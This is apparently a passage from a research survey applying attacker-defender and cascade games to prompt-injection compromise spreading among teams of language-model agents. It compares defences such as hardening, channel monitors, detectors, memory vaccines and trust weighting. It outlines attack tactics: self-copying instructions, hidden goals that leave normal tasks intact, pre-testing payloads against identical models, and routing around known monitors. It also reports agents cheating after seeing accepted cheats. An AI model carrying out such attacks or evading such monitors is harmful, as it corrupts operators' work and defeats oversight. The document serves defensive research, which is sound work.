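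Much less is known about the effect of network layout. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when the links were random and 26 per cent when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. One would expect this difference, since random links carry a cascade to new parts of the network sooner, but 12 networks were too few to confirm the effect. The other comparisons involve only six agents. An attacker's main decision in these games is which agents to seed, but nobody has yet measured how that choice changes the size of a cascade in a large network of agents.

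Recovery is the least understood part of how compromise spreads. Most of the games assume that an affected node stays affected, but agents can recover. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. But an instruction saved in a file that loads automatically survives the same reset. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with the warning often persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions, but they give no rate. They also point out that a defender may have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any that remain could reinfect the others.

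The rates may also change during a cascade. When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their action instructions for 20 hops, some of the altered versions that survived spread better than the originals. A defender who measures the transmission rate at the start could therefore underestimate the later rate.

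## Applying attacker-defender games to networks of language-model agents

The measured rates of spread are enough to set up a rough game for a team of agents. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes, in a message or a shared file. The attacker can seed only the agents that read outside input, such as customers' emails or web pages, and these are a minority in many teams. In most of the earlier games, the attacker could start at any unprotected node.

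The games already distinguish most of the defender's tools. A filter on incoming email is protection in the weak sense, since a compromised teammate can still pass a harmful instruction to the agent that reads the mail. Hardening an agent, for example with a warning in its standing instructions, gives imperfect protection against both email and teammates. Isolating an agent stops all harmful messages to and from it, but also stops it from doing its share of the work. Monitoring a channel blocks some harmful messages and some harmless ones.

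The earlier defenders had a fixed budget. The operator of a small team of agents could put a warning or a monitor almost everywhere and would pay mainly in lost work, so the cost belongs in the payoff. If c(P) is the work lost to a set of protections P, measured in compromised agents, the basic problem becomes:

min over P of [ c(P) + max over S with |S| ≤ k of σ(S, P) ]

The operator sets instructions and permissions in advance and can reset or disconnect agents once an attack appears, so the closest match is the three-stage game of vaccination, attack and protection. The attacker may know a lot about the team. *Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who has obtained the agents' messages and uses them to reconstruct who talks to whom, which makes the critical agents easier to target.

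### A coordinator and eight workers

Suppose a coordinating agent exchanges messages with eight workers, which don't message one another. Three of the workers read outside input. The attacker has one seed, a compromise crosses each link with probability 0.5, and a hardened agent never becomes compromised or passes a compromise on.

If the defender hardens nothing, the attacker seeds one of the three outward-facing workers. The compromise reaches the coordinator half the time, and from there it reaches each of the other seven workers half the time. The expected number of compromised agents is 1 + 0.5 + 7 × 0.25 = 3.25. If the defender hardens one outward-facing worker, the attacker seeds another, and the expected number falls only by the hardened worker's 0.25, to 3. If the defender hardens the coordinator, the compromise can't spread beyond the seeded worker, and the expected number falls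 to 1.

Secrecy doesn't change this choice. A defender who secretly hardens one of the three outward-facing workers at random stops a third of attacks and loses 2 agents on average, twice the loss from openly hardening the coordinator. Hardening all three workers would reduce the loss to zero, but requires three hardened agents instead of one. The example agrees with the protected-hub theorem that the coordinator is the best agent to harden, though isolating it would do the most harm because the workers would receive no assignments.

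The next version of the example adds a file that all eight workers read and edit. A compromised worker writes the instruction into the file with probability 0.5, and each worker who reads it there adopts it with probability 0.5. The file behaves like a second coordinator, except that it doesn't count as a lost agent when it is compromised.

| Hardened | Agents lost, messages only | Agents lost, with shared file |
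|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 5.50 |
| One outward-facing worker | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| The coordinator | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| The file | – | 3.25 |
| The coordinator and the file | – | 1.00 |

Hardening the coordinator is still the best single measure, but an attack can now also spread through the file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, notes that, in general, protecting one agent is not enough if an attacker can achieve the same effect another way. The problem gets worse as transmission becomes more likely. If every transmission succeeds, hardening the coordinator saves only the coordinator and hardening the file saves no agents, but hardening both saves eight of the nine. A defender who judges each measure separately would see little reason to adopt either, as with the power lines that were worth fortifying only in pairs.

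### The games that researchers have solved

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) is the one clear example of a solved game in which compromise spreads among language-model agents, though others may exist. It adapts the earlier CyGym simulator, in which an attacker takes over computers. In the adapted version, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and a compromised agent can pass them downstream.

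The attacker chooses which agent to target, how valuable a goal to plant, and how to plant it. One way is to add the goal to the agent's normal task. The agent still completes that task, so the defender has little to notice. The other is to hijack a tool call, which does more damage but is easier to detect. The defender can audit an agent, give it a corrective prompt, reset it or isolate it. Audits are unreliable, and a reset erases the agent's context. The attacker can't observe resets, so it has to use some of its moves to check which agents it still controls.

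This game differs from the basic interdiction problem because both sides choose their policies at the same time, without seeing the other's, and the payoffs are not zero-sum. The attacker gains the value of the goals it achieves, while the defender loses the value of the work those goals corrupt. The earlier guarantee that a defender can announce its odds without doing worse therefore doesn't apply, and an attacker who learns the defender's policy first might do better than the solution suggests.

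The solution method is a version of double oracle in which each strategy is a complete policy for playing the game. Filling in the payoff table is the computationally demanding step, since each entry takes many simulations. Lanier and colleagues show that many entries aren't needed. Checking that a defender has no reason to switch policies requires its payoffs only against the attacker policies that the solution uses, and the same holds for the attacker. If the players have n and m policies, of which the solution uses s and t, the number of entries needed is nt + ms − st. With 21 policies each and two in use on each side, the method needs 80 of the 441 entries. It predicts the others, and errors in those predictions can't make the solution easier to exploit.

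In the agent game, each side had seven policies, and 36 of the 49 payoffs were known at the start. The method reached its best result after simulating one more payoff, compared with four when it chose payoffs at random. These experiments measure how many simulations a solver needs to find an equilibrium, but they don't show which agents an operator should protect. The equilibrium is secure only against the seven attacker policies in the payoff table.

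Other proposals do not model how an attack spreads. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) recommends allocating safety resources using Stackelberg security games in which the attacker picks a single target. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models one attacker trying to talk one model out of its safety rules, and *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) models one sender of deceptive emails and one recipient.

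### Watching the channels that matter

The closest experimental test of committing to a defence before an attack concerns edges instead of nodes. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) ranked the channels in teams of five to seven agents by how much harm a corrupted message could do. The ranking can be computed without data on attacks, using the layout and trial runs on harmless tasks in which the researchers remove a channel or blank out its messages and record the loss of accuracy.

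In a customer-service team, a fifth of the channels accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks. Placing a detector on the top-ranked fifth prevented 32.2 per cent of attacks, compared with 14.0 per cent for a random fifth. Monitoring every channel prevented only slightly more, 34.0 per cent, and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues then let the defender guard two channels against an attacker who corrupts three. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

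| Guarded channels | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker also knows how the defender picks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

If an attacker knows that the defender always guards the top two, it targets the next three. If the defender instead draws at random from the top four, an attacker who knows the rule still doesn't know the outcome, and it succeeds less often. If s is the probability that the attacker knows how the defender picks, 9.2 + 49.1s per cent of attacks succeed against the fixed guard and 12.8 + 35s per cent against the random draw. The fixed guard is therefore better only if s is below about a quarter. These averages cover just six combinations of model and layout, and the attackers follow simple rules rather than computing a best response, so a cleverer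 attacker might do better against the random draw.

The same experiments raise a harder problem for the cascade models. Under an independent cascade, extra links can only help the attacker, but in the customer-service team they helped the defender. A single corrupted channel led to a wrong outcome about 35 per cent of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 10 per cent when every agent could message every other, because agents with several sources could notice that one of them was wrong. The type of attack probably explains the difference from the model. Li and colleagues replaced true information with false information, which other sources can contradict, whereas an instruction to copy itself and delete some files makes no claim for them to contradict. An operator worried about both kinds of attack has reasons to add links and reasons to remove them.

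Their results also support limiting the possible seeds to agents that read outside input. Corrupting internal channels did the most damage but requires an attacker who is already inside. Among channels that outsiders can reach more easily, messages from the agent that reads the customer database were more dangerous than those from the agent that talks to customers, because the other agents treated database records as fact.

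### Vaccines, detectors, trust and helpful seeds

A defender can prepare agents by editing what they remember. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné and colleagues (2025) gave agents false memories of having received a malicious instruction and handled it safely. These memory vaccines reduced the spread of malicious instructions and made agents less likely to carry them out. The study compared two kinds of vaccine with two versions of a general safety instruction. The defences tested also tended to make agents less willing to cooperate, which is the kind of loss that c(P) represents. Unlike the vaccine for bats in the firefighter games, a memory vaccine doesn't spread, so the operator has to give it to each agent.

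Other defences respond after the attack has begun. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector only on normal conversations, because operators rarely have labelled examples of attacks. The software turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and combines it with averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole team. During training, it adds random noise to some of the lists to simulate compromised agents. In use, it scores each agent by how little it resembles the rest of the team and cuts the links of agents with high scores.

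A score of this kind should work best early in a cascade. Suppose that in a team of nine, the healthy agents all resemble one another, the compromised agents all resemble one another, and the two groups have nothing in common. If two agents are compromised, they stand out, but if six are compromised, the three healthy agents stand out and the software would disconnect them instead. Real replies are less clear-cut, but a defender who relies on a healthy majority has to act before most of the agents are compromised.

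Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that earlier detectors overlooked agents persuaded by an attacker, which keep spreading the message after the attacker has gone. In their tests, final success rates were 11 per cent higher for attacks through memory and 30 per cent higher for attacks through tools when the defence dealt only with the original attackers than when it also dealt with the persuaded agents. Their system therefore replaces each attacker with a copy of a healthy agent and uses a language model to remove harmful content from persuaded agents' replies. It keeps all the links between agents.

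With agents running GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5 to 2.1 per cent and of memory attacks from 38.3 to 6.1 per cent. Prompt injections built on common-sense questions were harder to stop, and their success rate fell from 59.3 to 23.3 per cent. A newer detector, *SAIGuard* (2026), had the lowest or nearly the lowest attack success rates on chains, trees, stars and random networks in a comparison that included BlindGuard. Zhou and colleagues used standard collections of attacks, so they didn't measure how well the system handles an attacker who designs a message to get past it.

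Instead of cutting a suspect's links, a defender can weaken them. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe agents' discussions with a model that sociologists use for human opinions. At each step:

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs]

Here γ measures how stubbornly an agent keeps its initial belief, α measures how slowly it revises its current belief, and the weights measure how much it trusts each neighbour. Abedini and colleagues found that the model closely matched real discussions between language-model agents, and that one stubborn, persuasive agent could take over a team.

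The formula shows why in a network of six agents that all talk to one another. One is an attacker whose belief stays at 1, while the other five start at 0, give each neighbour a weight of 0.2, and have α = 0. If γ is 0, the five eventually reach 1 as long as they give the attacker any weight at all. If γ is 0.2, they settle at 0.44. Lowering the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.05, and sharing the rest among the honest agents, brings them down to 0.17. Raising γ to 0.5 instead has the same effect, but it also makes the agents discount useful corrections from one another. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer to adjust trust during the discussion, and report that this worked even against attackers who adapted to it.

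*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) uses a similar idea, lowering an agent's score when it behaves badly, and reports that the system can tolerate teams in which more than half the agents are adversaries. Both methods may have trouble with a cascade, because a newly compromised agent keeps the trust it earned while healthy. However, the opinion model accounts for the influence of honest neighbours, which was large in Vaid's experiments with warnings.

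The defender can also place seeds, as in the counterinsurgency game. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a small model to argue for cooperation and placed it in teams of five that vote on whether to cooperate with a rival team. One seed among four ordinary teammates raised the rate of cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the seed could vote and state its choice but not give reasons, the rate was 38 per cent, so most of the effect came from its arguments. Arguments can also backfire, as 28 votes by teammates across these games moved away from cooperation, while 61 moved towards it.

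Hsing and colleagues also report that trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of trades in a survival simulation, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained ones. The simulation compared a fully trained population with an untrained one, so the result is not evidence of spread. The voting experiment does show spread, but it tested the seed only against uncooperative teammates. To use such seeds as a defence, an operator would need to know how they perform against a rival seed spreading something else.

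### When identical agents fail together

The coordinator example assumes that each transmission succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful if all nine agents run the same model with the same warning, because a payload (the attacker's text) that gets past the warning once may get past it every time.

Suppose tests show that the warning fails in 5 per cent of exposures. Each agent might fail 5 per cent of the time by chance, whatever the payload. Or 5 per cent of payloads might beat every copy of the agent and the rest none. Both would produce the same test result, but they imply very different cascades in the team without the shared file:

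| | Each agent fails 5% of the time | 5% of payloads beat every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number compromised | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance that all nine are compromised | 2 in a trillion | 5% |
| Average number compromised if the attacker first tests 20 payloads privately | 0.05 | 5.8 |

The last row matters most because an attacker with access to the same model and a similar warning can try payloads in private and use only one that works. The chance of finding one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. These tests don't help if failures are random, because a payload that worked in private is then no more likely than any other to work next time.

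Measurements of the correlation between identical agents' failures are hard to find. The truth presumably lies between the two columns. The rewritten message that Papadopoulos and colleagues singled out got past their warning in only about 5 per cent of first meetings, so chance plays some part even when the payload is fixed. An operator could learn more by testing each of many payloads on many copies of an agent and checking whether the failures cluster on a few payloads.

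If they do, mixing models helps protect the team. If the coordinator runs a different model, with its own unrelated 5 per cent of payloads that beat it, a payload that beats the workers usually stops at the seed, and the average loss falls from 0.45 to 0.07 agents. With the shared file, the average loss would be 0.40, because the workers can infect one another without the coordinator. Some defences make the team more uniform. The system that Zhou and colleagues built replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks healthiest, including its model, role, memory and tools.

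Correlated failures don't make the mathematics much harder. Each scenario that Tanınmış Ersüs samples fixes the outcome on every link at once, so a modeller can draw scenarios in which links fail together. The attacker's seeds still have diminishing returns within each scenario, and therefore on average, so the greedy method keeps its 63 per cent guarantee. But none of the games described so far lets the attacker test payloads before choosing seeds, or lets the defender decide which agents run which model.

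### Changing payloads, links and owners

Payloads can also change during the attack, because the attacker revises them or agents reword them when passing them on. Existing games allow attackers to adapt, but mainly by changing their route. In the model by Kouam and Rass, the intruder decides at each compromised node where to go next. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the attacker can switch to another security control after each failed attempt, and a defender who assumes the attacker follows a simple rule can do badly. The game by Lanier and colleagues comes closest to modeling a changing payload, since the attacker can choose a new way of planting its instructions each time. None of these games includes a payload that becomes more infectious as it spreads, as some did in the 20-hop chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran.

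Links between agents change whenever one agent starts another or asks a new one for help. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) lets the defender choose which link to activate after seeing which node the attacker has picked, in a network whose members try to agree on a value. Over several rounds, however, the attacker follows a fixed rule and only the defender optimises. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) considers where to put decoys on a network whose layout changes, which requires a new solution after each change. The ranking by Li and colleagues needs channels that last long enough to measure. None of the games above models a cascade in which agents create new links while the compromise is spreading.

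Agents that work together may belong to different companies. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) stress that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so each owner testing its own agents isn't enough. Owners may also lack the incentive to protect their agents. In the coordinator example, hardening the coordinator prevents 2.25 infections per attack, but only 0.5 of these are infections of the coordinator itself. If hardening costs as much as losing one agent, a separate owner would refuse to pay for it, although the team as a whole would gain. Existing theory covers separate ownership best. Acemoglu and colleagues, Cerdeiro and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues all analyse contagion when several parties decide on their own protection, though nobody seems to have applied their results to language-model agents.

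False alarms are the most familiar drawback. If a detector independently gives a false alarm for each healthy agent in 5 per cent of rounds, it wrongly flags at least one of the nine in 37 per cent of rounds, and sometimes that agent is the coordinator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that defences which monitor agents or rearrange their links can stop part of the spread but often leave the team without a usable result. The paper's own method intervenes only on messages. With one of the method's faster settings, teams built with the MetaGPT framework produced a safe and usable result in 79.2 per cent of runs under one kind of attack and 97.5 per cent under another.

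Several games can represent this drawback. Lanier and colleagues penalize the defender for resets, and in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* stronger controls also slow down legitimate users. Setting the right penalty is difficult. Suppose one task in 100 brings an attack, and hardening the coordinator makes it refuse or spoil one legitimate task in 25. Per task, hardening prevents 0.0225 infections and ruins 0.04 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if a compromised agent does more harm than about 1.8 ruined tasks. That is probably true of an agent that can delete a customer's files, but it may not be true of one that only drafts replies.
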